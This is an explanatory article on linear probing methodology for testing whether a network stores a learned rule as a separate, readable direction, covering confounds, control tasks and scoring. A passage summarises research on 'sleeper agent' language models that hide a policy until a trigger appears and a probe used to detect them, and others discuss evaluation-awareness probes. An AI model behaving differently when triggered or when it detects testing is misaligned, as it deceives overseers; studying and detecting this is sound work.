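# Testing whether a neural network represents a learned rule as a separate, readable direction

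## What it means for a rule to be a separate, readable direction

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using a set of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input at one position, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of an image. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right, but nobody decides in advance what the activations will encode. Researchers therefore have to examine the activations to find out how a network represents something it learned.

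A rule here is either a regularity the network has learned to follow or a setting that determines which of several regularities it currently follows. The network may represent a rule along one direction in its activations, separate from other variables, or it may mix the rule with them.

### Activations, directions and linear probes

An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies an image network in which d is 768. A direction, or axis, is a unit vector u in that space. The position of an activation h along that direction is u·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of several directions. For example, two directions span a plane.

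One reason to look for directions instead of single entries, the network's "neurons", is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, describes this pattern. Another reason applies to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Their layers add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, and no operation on that total singles out individual entries, so a variable can lie along any direction in it.

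A linear probe is a small classifier that an experimenter fits to the activations of a frozen network. For a label with two values it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector of d weights, b is a single number, and p is the probability the probe assigns to the first value. The unit vector w/‖w‖ is the probe's direction. Suppose d = 3, w = (2, 1, −2) and b = −0.1. For the activation (1.0, 0.5, 0.2), w·h is 2.1, so p = σ(2.0), about 0.88. For the activation (−0.6, 0.5, 0.4), w·h is −1.5, so p = σ(−1.6), about 0.17. Since w has length 3, the two activations sit at positions 0.7 and −0.5 along the probe's direction, and p depends on an activation only through this position.

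Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many points in the network without changing it. Their probe handles any number of classes and reduces to the formula above when there are two. Fitting it is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one.

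### The colour-or-shape example

Suppose a network sees a red or blue shape, either a circle or a square, together with a cue indicating whether to report the colour or the shape. The rule r is the cue's setting, with r = +1 for "report colour" and r = −1 for "report shape". Let s be a feature of the stimulus, here its colour, with s = +1 for red and s = −1 for blue. The network answers "left" for red and "right" for blue when reporting colour, and "left" for a circle and "right" for a square when reporting shape. The correct answer for a red circle is therefore "left" under both rules, but for a red square it is "left" under the colour rule and "right" under the shape rule. Only stimuli for which the two rules give different answers show which rule the network is following.

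Neuroscientists have long used tasks of this sort. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) simulated networks on these tasks and found that they can learn in a "lazy" or a "rich" way. In lazy learning, random projections spread the input over many hidden units, which makes learning fast. In rich learning, which is slower but more robust, the hidden units acquire structured representations that favour the relevant features, for instance by placing the tasks on orthogonal low-dimensional surfaces. Both kinds of learning solve the task, so correct answers do not show how a network stores r.

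Similar measurements exist for animals. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, monkeys switched between tasks, and a classifier was trained to distinguish two of the tasks using neural activity. While the monkeys were doing a third task, the classifier could still identify which of the two had come before, with 62 per cent accuracy. That accuracy is modest, but it means that a rule can be readable while a different one is in force.

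### Four claims about the rule

"The network represents the rule" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts in the example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A linear probe recovers r on new examples | Accuracy on new examples is at chance, or the probe succeeds only by reading something that happens to vary with r |
| Separate | One direction gives r for red and blue items alike, and colour does not shift the reading | A probe fitted on red items fails on blue ones, or the reading moves with s |
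| Produced by training | Training made r readable, or gave it a direction of its own | The same architecture with random weights gives the same result |
| Used | The network's answer depends on the value of r at that place | Changing r there, and nothing else, leaves the answer to a red square as it was |

A direction can be readable in a weaker or stronger sense. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. Weak decodability requires only that a linear signal correlate with the variable on data like the probe's training data. Strong decodability also requires the signal to pass a test in which the experimenter changes the input factors that the variable depends on. The paper places steerability beyond both, meaning that editing the signal changes what the model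 does.

If a probe can read a rule from a trained network, that does not by itself show that the network learned the rule in training. The inference is especially weak in the colour-or-shape example, because the cue is part of the input and even a network with random weights will carry it forward in some form. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of a small, untrained network for handwritten digits cut the probe's error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports several language studies in which random features also held a good deal of readable information.

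### Why none of this shows that the network uses the rule

A network can learn a rule and represent it as a separate, readable direction without using it. Suppose a network learns the colour-or-shape task so that one unit in a middle layer holds r and nothing else, and later layers use that unit to choose an answer. We then freeze everything up to and including that layer and train the rest to always report the colour. The later layers no longer need the unit, so their weights on it can fall to zero. If they do, the rule is still perfectly readable from its own direction, where training put it, but it no longer affects the network's answers.

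In a real network, a probe can recover information from activations that no longer affect the output. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a vision transformer to count between one and ten objects in an image, which it did without error. In the last layers, probes on the image patches that contained objects recovered the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy. Yet when they replaced those activations with activations from an image with a different count, the prediction did not change. They tentatively suggest that the attention mechanism has by then stopped passing information from the patches to the classification token, the position from which the network produces its answer.

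The reverse also occurs in the same network. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly from the object patches, yet swapping a single patch's activation could change the prediction from one object to two. A weak probe score therefore does not prove that the activations at that location have no effect on the prediction.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar gap in two multimodal models. In Chameleon-7B, a probe read the variable well from layer 0 through layer 15, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. In one pathway of BAGEL, the variable could be read well at only some layers, and moving the activation along a single direction had no effect. The model could still use the variable through several directions at once.

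Evidence is mixed on whether language models trained on ordinary text use the properties that probes find. Belinkov reports that Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a model's activations and found that a high probe score for a property did not necessarily mean a large drop in performance when it was removed. But Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust activations and improved a model's performance on sentences that test agreement between subject and verb. So networks use some of what probes find, but we can't identify which part from the probe score. Belinkov also describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes could learn to read a property from a trained model even though the property had the same value in every training example and so could not help with the task.

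Showing that a network uses a direction does not establish what that direction computes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component computes). Suppose that changing r makes the network answer "right" to a red square. The direction may switch the network between the two rules, or the change may only have disturbed the colour signal later in the network.

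### Why the usual readout is linear, and what that assumes

The oldest argument for linear probes comes from the way classifiers end. The last layer of a typical network is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the layer before it to make the classes linearly separable. Alain and Bengio add a point about information. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does:

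I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

A later layer never holds more information about the input than an earlier one, but probes do better on later layers because the information is easier to read there. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probe error fell from 99 per cent on the raw input to 31 per cent at the last point measured. Similarly, a photograph of a lion printed as a long string of digits still contains the lion, but no one could quickly recognize it. Linear probes measure how easily a variable can be read linearly from a layer, and a later linear operation in the network would depend on the same property.

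A linear probe also does little computation of its own, whereas a flexible nonlinear probe might compute the rule from scattered information that the network never combines. Not everyone accepts this as a reason to prefer simple probes. Belinkov cites Pimentel and colleagues, who argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. The disagreement largely disappears once the question is specified, because a complex probe is better for estimating total information and a linear probe is better for testing whether there is a readable direction.

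The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts as directions. In its strong form, every activation is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of that concept in the input. In the weak form, only some concepts are stored this way. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form in the success of linear probes and of interventions along single directions. They also list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

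In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to derive linear structure from the transformer architecture. In a transformer, the matrices that carry content from one position to another and the matrix that produces the output scores are both linear maps. Suppose such a map reads a feature from the activation h as w·h. If two contexts give the same reading, their activations can differ only in directions orthogonal to w. The part of the activation that matters for the feature must then lie in the same subspace in every context.

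The argument is sound for features that a linear map can already decode, but it does not show that any particular rule is one of them. In their own experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. In some training runs, however, the network learned a circular arrangement of the numbers, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

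They also concede that the argument may not apply to features that act through nonlinear gating, such as the computation that decides which positions a transformer attends to. This matters here because a setting that selects between colour and shape could work as a gate. A linear readout is thus a reasonable first choice for testing a rule, and if it fails, the safe conclusion is that the rule is not linearly readable at that place, though it may be present there in another form.

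### Why the answer matters, and the order of the tests

Someone who wants to monitor a rule needs it to be readable in conditions the probe was not trained on, and separate enough that other variables do not set off false alarms. Barez and colleagues describe a case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who worked with "sleeper agent" language models, which are trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular year in the prompt. They took the model's average activation after a "yes" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average after a "no". The resulting direction ranked triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99 per cent of the time. They suggested that the two kinds of input lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The direction is therefore a good alarm, but weak evidence that the hidden policy has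 its own separate direction. Such an alarm can also become inaccurate if the network stops using the variable, because the reading may stay at "shape" while the answers follow colour.

Changing a rule requires more than reading it. The usual method adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, which has no effect if the network does not use the rule at that place. If the direction also encodes colour, adding it may cause later layers to process a blue square as red. Anyone who wants to attribute the rule to a particular round of training also needs to know whether that training produced the direction.

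Each test builds on the ones before it. The experimenter first builds examples in which only the rule differs, because a flaw in them would make every later result unreliable. The experimenter then measures how readable the rule is, compares that score with baselines, and checks whether one direction is enough. Testing whether that direction is separate from colour and shape makes sense only after these steps. The experimenter then uses saved copies of the network from different points in training to find when the rule became readable and whether this happened before the network began to follow it. Finally, the experimenter removes the direction and then changes the rule's value. These interventions come last because both require a direction that the experimenter already has reason to trust.

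## Building examples in which only the rule differs

A probe will use any property that separates its two groups of examples. If every "report colour" example contains a red item and every "report shape" example a blue one, a probe can recover the rule label r perfectly from the item's colour. A property that varies with the rule label in this way is a confound. More examples collected in the same way would contain the same confound, so the experimenter has to remove it when choosing the inputs.

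### Crossing the rule with every other factor

In a crossed design, each value of the rule occurs equally often with each value of every other factor. The colour-or-shape task has four items and two rules, which makes eight combinations, or cells.

| Item | Correct answer under the colour rule (r = +1) | Correct answer under the shape rule (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | left | left |
| Red square | left | right |
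| Blue circle | right | left |
| Blue square | right | right |

When every cell has the same number of examples, half the items under each rule are red, half are circles and half have "left" as the correct answer. Colour, shape or answer on its own therefore predicts the rule r no better than chance.

The two rules disagree about red squares, with r = +1 always meaning "left" and r = −1 always meaning "right". If the examples were all red squares, a probe on a late layer could therefore find r by reading the answer the network is about to give. Blue circles reverse that pairing. Red circles and blue squares have the same answer under both rules, so a probe that tells the rules apart on them cannot be reading the answer.

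The experimenter cannot vary the cue independently of the rule, because the cue sets the rule. "Report the colour" always means r = +1, so a probe might recognise the phrase instead of the rule. To check for this, the experimenter can write several wordings for each rule and test the probe on wordings absent from its training data. With four items, two rules, six wordings per rule and 20 examples of each combination, varied in size and position, there are 4 × 2 × 6 × 20 = 960 examples. The probe trains on four wordings per rule (640 examples) and is tested on the other two (320 examples). A random split would put every wording in both the training and test sets, so a probe that had only learned to recognise phrases would pass.

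*Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, a brain-imaging study, shows how to measure how much a classifier can learn from such a factor alone. Its classifier distinguished people expecting to see a house from people expecting a face, but four geometric shapes always preceded houses and four others always preceded faces. The researchers therefore regrouped the shapes so that each group had two house shapes and two face shapes, with responses and rewards also balanced, and ran the classifier again on all eight such groupings. If it could still tell the groups apart, it had to be using the shapes themselves. The same check works for cues if each group contains half the colour wordings and half the shape wordings. If a probe can separate these groups, the activations identify individual wordings, and only the score on held-out wordings is evidence about the rule.

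Discarding the trials that the network got wrong can also unbalance a balanced design, for example by removing more red squares under the shape rule than under the colour rule. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions*, another brain-imaging study, balanced response direction and task rule by analysing a random subset of trials, and repeated this 100 times. Repeating the draw keeps the result from depending on which trials a single draw left out.

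### Length, format and wording

Text has many more confounds than coloured shapes do. Research on evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, has encountered several. For example, tests are often multiple-choice questions, while ordinary requests are conversational, so a probe meant to detect tests can succeed by recognising the layout.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from user prompts. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user prompts 113, so Devbunova first matched their lengths by drawing equal numbers of both from each of 30 length bins. The probe still relied on format. It classified 94.5 per cent of user prompts as evaluation after a language model rewrote them as structured benchmark questions, but none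 of the conversational test prompts. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone, without adding structure, had almost no effect.

When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of context and format, the 94.5 per cent fell to 7.2 per cent, and the probe recognised every conversational test prompt. This large improvement does not establish that the probe now detects context, because context was still confounded with source. All the deployment prompts, in both formats, came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets. The probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter.

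Generating both classes in the same way removes differences in source. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used one language model and one prompt to produce all the examples for a concept, though it warns that subtle patterns may still reveal the label. Another way to remove these differences is to write matched pairs. Each of the 16 pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) presents one task in two framings of similar style and length, and none comes from the datasets used to test the probe.

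Even when two framings are matched, the resulting direction depends on which framings were chosen. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, put identical task text in each, and took the difference in mean activations for each of the 36 pairings. Across ten models, directions built from the same pairing but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. Directions built from different pairings had a cosine of 0.3749. A single task was enough to recover a pairing's direction almost exactly, so a hundred more tasks in the same framing would have added very little.

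The choice of framing also changed the conclusions. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and log model size went from +0.94 to −0.82 when Noël changed only the deployment framing. Four models is a small sample, but the trend for a given framing was similar on separate halves of the test items, so chance variation among those items does not explain the reversal. Experimenters should therefore vary whole templates and hold out whole templates for testing.

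### When the label and the dataset coincide

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) set out to expose a flaw in experimental design. They tested whether a language model represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently, where abduction is inference to the best explanation. They took 250 questions each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction, and labelled each question with the mode its dataset is supposed to test. They ran all 750 through Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, and trained a linear probe on each layer's activation at the last input token.

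The probe's accuracy at predicting the mode was near chance in the early layers and reached 100 per cent at layer 32. But a probe trained to predict the source dataset necessarily scored 100 per cent too, because each mode corresponded to exactly one dataset. When Sahoo and colleagues removed αNLI, which has two answer options instead of four, the probe still separated the other two datasets almost perfectly, so the number of options was not the only difference it could use.

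Sahoo and colleagues then tried to subtract format from the activations. They fitted a regression that predicted each activation from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and kept only the residual, the part that the regression did not predict. A probe on the residuals scored about 33.5 per cent, against a chance level of 33.3. They concluded that format explained the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remained.

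That conclusion does not follow, because the regression would have produced the same result whatever the network represented. Write h_i for the activation of question i and m_k for the mean activation of dataset k. A least-squares regression on the source alone predicts m_k for every question in dataset k, so the residual is

e_i = h_i − m_k.

The residuals average zero within each dataset, even if further features are added to the regression. Each mode corresponds to exactly one dataset, so the residuals also average zero within each mode. Suppose that some direction encoded the mode, with average positions of 2 for deduction, 0 for induction and −2 for abduction. The regression would subtract 2, 0 and −2, leaving all three averages at 0, and a linear probe cannot separate classes whose means are equal. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its predictions slightly, so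 their means were only nearly equal.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source dataset may have removed genuine signal, and propose regressing out only the number of options and the response length. That would show how much those two features contribute, but it could not separate reasoning mode from dataset style. The datasets would still differ in vocabulary and subject, and no question combines one dataset's style with another's mode. Separating the two would require new examples, such as deductive, inductive and abductive questions about the same passages with the same number of options. Sahoo and colleagues recommend benchmarks of this kind.

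Their other evidence is also weaker than it looks. They compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each mode, and the best match was the intended mode 42.5 per cent of the time. They took this as a sign that the model reasons much the same way throughout. But if they scored all 750 texts, 42.5 per cent is about five standard errors above chance. By their own criterion, a result significantly above chance would suggest that the model does adapt its reasoning. The match could equally reflect the subject matter of the three datasets.

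They also tried steering the model by adding a multiple of the difference between two modes' mean activations while it generated its answer. This corrected 40.0 per cent of the answers on a set of up to 15 questions that the model had previously got wrong, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions. Five random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With so few questions, the test could have detected only a large effect. It also measured mainly whether answers became correct, and the mode of reasoning can change without affecting that.

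The study therefore shows that a perfect probe score on these three datasets is not evidence that the network represents reasoning modes, though the network may still represent them.

Regression is a reasonable correction when the confound and the label overlap only partly, for example when prompts for one rule are longer on average but many lengths occur under both rules. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar people and places, used regression to control for the length of their names. The researchers fitted it on the training data only and then applied it to both the training and test data, so the test items did not influence their own correction. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* adds an easy check, which is to predict the label from the confound alone. In Sahoo and colleagues' datasets, that prediction would have been perfect.

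### The same word in and out of its role

Rules often come with a characteristic word, so a probe may detect the word instead of the rule. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) addresses this problem in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model, by using three sets of prompts. The sets for the Python `for` loop are listed below.

- Set A contains real loops, such as `for x in range(n):`.
- Set B contains the word `for` where it does not start a loop: in a comment, in a string, as part of a name, or in a different construction that also uses the word.
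- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to loops.

Wilam records each neuron's activation at the word `for` and subtracts its mean over set B from its mean over set A. The subtraction cancels the part of the activation that doesn't depend on the word's role, leaving the response to its role. Activations are scaled using set C. If a neuron has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ on the ordinary code in set C, at the same kind of position, an activation x becomes z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀, so a difference of 2 means two of those standard deviations. Wilam reads individual neurons, but the same sets would work for a probe that looks for a direction.

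Everything around the loop varies at rates measured across 253,398 Python files. This avoids the arbitrary surroundings of hand-written templates while keeping the control that a sample of real code would lack. Sets A and B each have 720 prompts, made by placing each of eight basic forms in 90 different surroundings. Wilam generates the whole collection twice to see how much the readings change by chance. When Wilam trains a probe for comparison, it is tested on basic forms that were left out of its training data entirely.

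Even this design missed one of its targets, which was for neighbouring constructions to appear in sets A and B at rates differing by no more than 0.15. For each of the eight constructions where this applied, the largest difference was between 0.19 and 0.68. Reweighting the `for` prompts to remove the mismatch changed the reading almost three times as much as regenerating the prompts did. Wilam could find this out because the generator logged every choice it made, which is worth doing in much smaller experiments too.

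In the colour-or-shape task, set A would contain cues such as "Report the colour". Set B would contain cues where the same word doesn't determine the answer, such as "The last question was about colour. Now report the shape." If a probe gives the same reading for both sets, it is detecting the word "colour" rather than the rule.

### Scoring the probe against surface features

Some differences between the classes will survive any amount of matching. The experimenter can measure how much they matter by training a second classifier that sees only the surface of the input and asking how far the probe improves on it. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, built such a baseline to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. The surface classifier received letter sequences, text length, the share of digits and punctuation, averaged word embeddings that the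 network had not yet processed, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigned to the text. The excess separability at layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = BA_ℓ − BA_nuis,

where BA_ℓ is the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) and BA_nuis is that of the surface classifier. If the probe scores 0.90 and the surface classifier 0.84, the network's activations add 0.06. Random-label control tasks do not provide this information, because randomising the labels also breaks their link with the surface features.

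Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy can overstate what the probe adds when the classifier has too many features to fit well. Braun simulated models that had not seen the questions and tested the largest Δ_ℓ across layers. The false positive rate was 3 per cent with 96 surface features and 99 per cent with 1,200. The larger set was harder to fit from a few hundred examples, so the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the probe seemed to add more than it did.

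Braun therefore tested how accuracy changes from layer to layer, using weights that sum to zero so that BA_nuis cancels out. This worked in simulation, but on real models the estimated correction for surface differences was noisier than the chance variation it was meant to be judged against. One result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745 once Braun accounted for that noise, and none of the tests on real models found contamination. For a rule probe, Δ_ℓ is best used as a warning. A value near zero means that the surface could explain the score, and how strongly a positive value counts against that explanation depends on how strong the surface classifier is.

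Braun also requires that a person reading only the text be unable to guess which set an item came from. This is impossible when a written cue specifies the rule, because the reader can see the cue. The condition can still apply to the rest of the input, and the surface classifier should be tested on the same held-out wordings as the probe. If the classifier succeeds on them, perhaps because every colour cue contains the word "colour", the held-out wordings are too similar to the training ones.

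Test sets need the same scrutiny as training sets. Noël examined a widely used test set in which the "evaluation" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" examples are real user requests. Directions built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

### Choosing the label when two rules are present

Each example so far uses one rule. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies prompts that contain evidence for two rules. Each prompt gives a language model solved problems such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", and the model has to infer which operation the question mark stands for and apply it to a new pair of numbers. The researchers changed one of the solved problems to follow a different operation.

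This single change lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across four models and two tasks, and by as much as 58 points. When it turned a correct answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the minority operation 81 per cent of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent of the time in Llama-3.2-3B.

Jiao and colleagues trained separate probes for addition, subtraction and multiplication, using 600 examples for each. The target operation appeared in one, two, three or all four of the solved problems in 300 examples, with 75 examples for each count, and in none of the problems in the other 300. They shuffled the order of the problems so that a probe could not rely on position. When all four problems used the same operation, the probe for that operation gave a high reading and the others stayed low. When one problem used a different operation, the probes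 for both operations rose above baseline, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The models' predictions, decoded layer by layer, favoured particular operations only in the late layers.

Jiao and colleagues infer that the models encode both rules and resolve the conflict later. The finding that they encode both is partly a result of how the label was chosen. The label records whether an operation appears in the solved problems, and a quarter of the positive examples contain it only once, so the probe was trained to respond even to a single conflicting problem. The prompt lists the three possible operations but does not say which one the question mark stands for, so the models may well have worked it out from the numbers. But the numbers also provide a shortcut, because multiplying usually gives large results and subtracting gives small ones, and shuffling does not change this. Matching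 the results does not fully solve the problem, since 4 + 2, 3 × 2 and 8 − 2 all give 6 but start with different numbers. A surface classifier that sees each number separately would show how much of the probe's success these shortcuts explain.

Jiao and colleagues also switched off small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. This raised accuracy on the conflicting prompts by up to 11 per cent in relative terms, whereas switching off random heads lowered it, so the selected heads contribute to the errors. The experiment did not change the directions that the probes had found, and therefore does not show that the models use those directions.

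To find out which rule a model is following, the experimenter would need to label the prompts differently, by the operation that the model's answer follows. If every prompt contained three additions and one multiplication, the two classes would contain the same evidence. Jiao and colleagues found that the position of the conflicting problem affects how often the model fails, so each position has to be equally common in both classes.

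## Scoring how readable the rule is

After settling the examples and labels, the experimenter fits a probe and scores how well it reads the rule. The common scores measure different things, so two networks can tie on one and differ widely on another.

### Accuracy, AUROC and margin

Held-out accuracy is the share of examples outside the probe's training data that the probe classifies correctly. In the balanced colour-or-shape design, guessing gives 50 per cent. Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold as well as its direction. Suppose new cue wordings shift every activation by the same amount along that direction. The "report colour" examples may all still lie above the "report shape" examples, but if both groups now fall on the same side of the threshold, accuracy drops to 50 per cent.

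AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random example with r = +1 gets a higher reading than a random example with r = −1:

AUROC = P(w·h₊ > w·h₋).

AUROC is 0.5 for a direction that ranks the two rules no better than chance and 1 for one that ranks them perfectly. It is still 1 after the shift just described, so it is a good measure of whether a direction represents the rule. But it overstates how well a probe would work as an alarm, because whoever builds the alarm has to choose the threshold in advance.

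Both scores stop rising once they are perfect, which also makes them poor at showing change between checkpoints. The margin can still rise. For example i, it is the signed distance from the probe's decision boundary:

m_i = r_i (w·h_i + b) / ‖w‖.

The earlier probe has w = (2, 1, −2) and b = −0.1. If its two activations came from r = +1 and r = −1, their margins are 2.0/3 = 0.67 and 1.6/3 = 0.53. The margin depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation in a layer were ten times as long, the margins would be ten times as large, though the rule would be no easier to read. Dividing the margin by the standard deviation of the readings within each rule removes this effect and lets the experimenter compare layers.

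Experimenters usually compute their chosen score at every layer and report the best one, which inflates the result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes for correctness on medical questions in four language models and reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled training labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But at the best layer for each model and style of question, shuffled labels gave AUROCs as high as 0.622. Probes trained on the real labels still did better, but a best-layer AUROC of 0.62 would not be evidence of readability here. The right comparison for a best-layer score is therefore the best-layer score under shuffled labels.

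### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe has its own weights and may learn the labels instead of reading them from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model with a word-embedding layer and two further layers, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones, so that every occurrence of "dog" has the same tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can score well, but only by identifying each word and recalling the tag it memorised.

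Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer after the embeddings, Hewitt and Liang obtained these percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones, so the larger probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

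The probes also made different errors. The nonlinear probe often tagged proper nouns ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it picked up separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a proper noun, then combined them itself.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). On an untrained version, it reached 96.3 per cent accuracy with a selectivity of only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang attribute the lower selectivity to word identity, which is easier to recover from the first layer and the untrained network, and which probes there use as a shortcut to predict the tag.

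For the colour-or-shape task, regrouping the cue wordings as described earlier gives a control task of this kind. It works only if the same wordings appear in the probe's training and test sets. If the test wordings are new, their random labels are unpredictable, so control accuracy stays at 50 per cent and selectivity adds nothing to plain accuracy. Testing on new wordings already rules out memorised wordings as an explanation for the probe's accuracy. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

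Control labels can follow any structure that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot account for their scores.

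Shuffling can also remove all the structure that a probe could memorise. *Refit the Probe* (2026) built its control task by giving each input sequence the whole label sequence of a different input. On one task, control accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes reached almost 100 per cent. The real probes' success therefore can't be explained by how often each label occurs at each position. The control does not show that the probe is bad at memorising, because memorising the shuffled labels would not help it on new sequences.

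### Why selectivity also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe can learn. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested that assumption. If only the probe learns the task, control accuracy should be the same whatever network the probe is attached to. Li and colleagues ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2, an early language model, and on a copy with random weights. Control accuracy was lower on the random copy, falling from 48.75 to 35.76 per cent for a linear probe and from 69.58 to 45.71 per cent for a probe with a hidden layer.

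Li and colleagues noticed the problem because two checks on their method disagreed. The method prompts GPT-2 for the tag directly, after a tuned prefix of 200 artificial tokens. On the random network it scored 13.14 per cent, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that the method learns little by itself. But on the trained network it scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, which made it the least selective of the three methods.

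A drop in control accuracy can therefore mean that the probe memorises less or that the activations identify individual words less clearly. Hewitt and Liang rely on the second possibility to explain their results for ELMo's layers. Selectivity is safest for choosing between probes on the same activations. When comparing layers or networks, the experimenter should report the real and control accuracies separately, since a fall in control accuracy alone can raise selectivity.

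### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating mutual information, the number of bits that the activation h provides about the label r. A probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(r; h) = H(r) − H(r | h) ≥ H(r) − L.

Here H(r) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation (1 bit for a balanced two-way label), H(r | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and L is the probe's average loss in bits on data like the test set. A better probe has a lower L and so gives a tighter bound, which is why they prefer complex probes. They also see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

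Pimentel and colleagues' argument also undermines probing itself. By the inequality that Alain and Bengio cite, activations cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. They contain exactly as much if no two sentences produce the same activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption for the language model BERT. A layer that has computed the rule then scores no higher on this measure than the raw text of the cue. Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a more formal definition of "ease of extraction".

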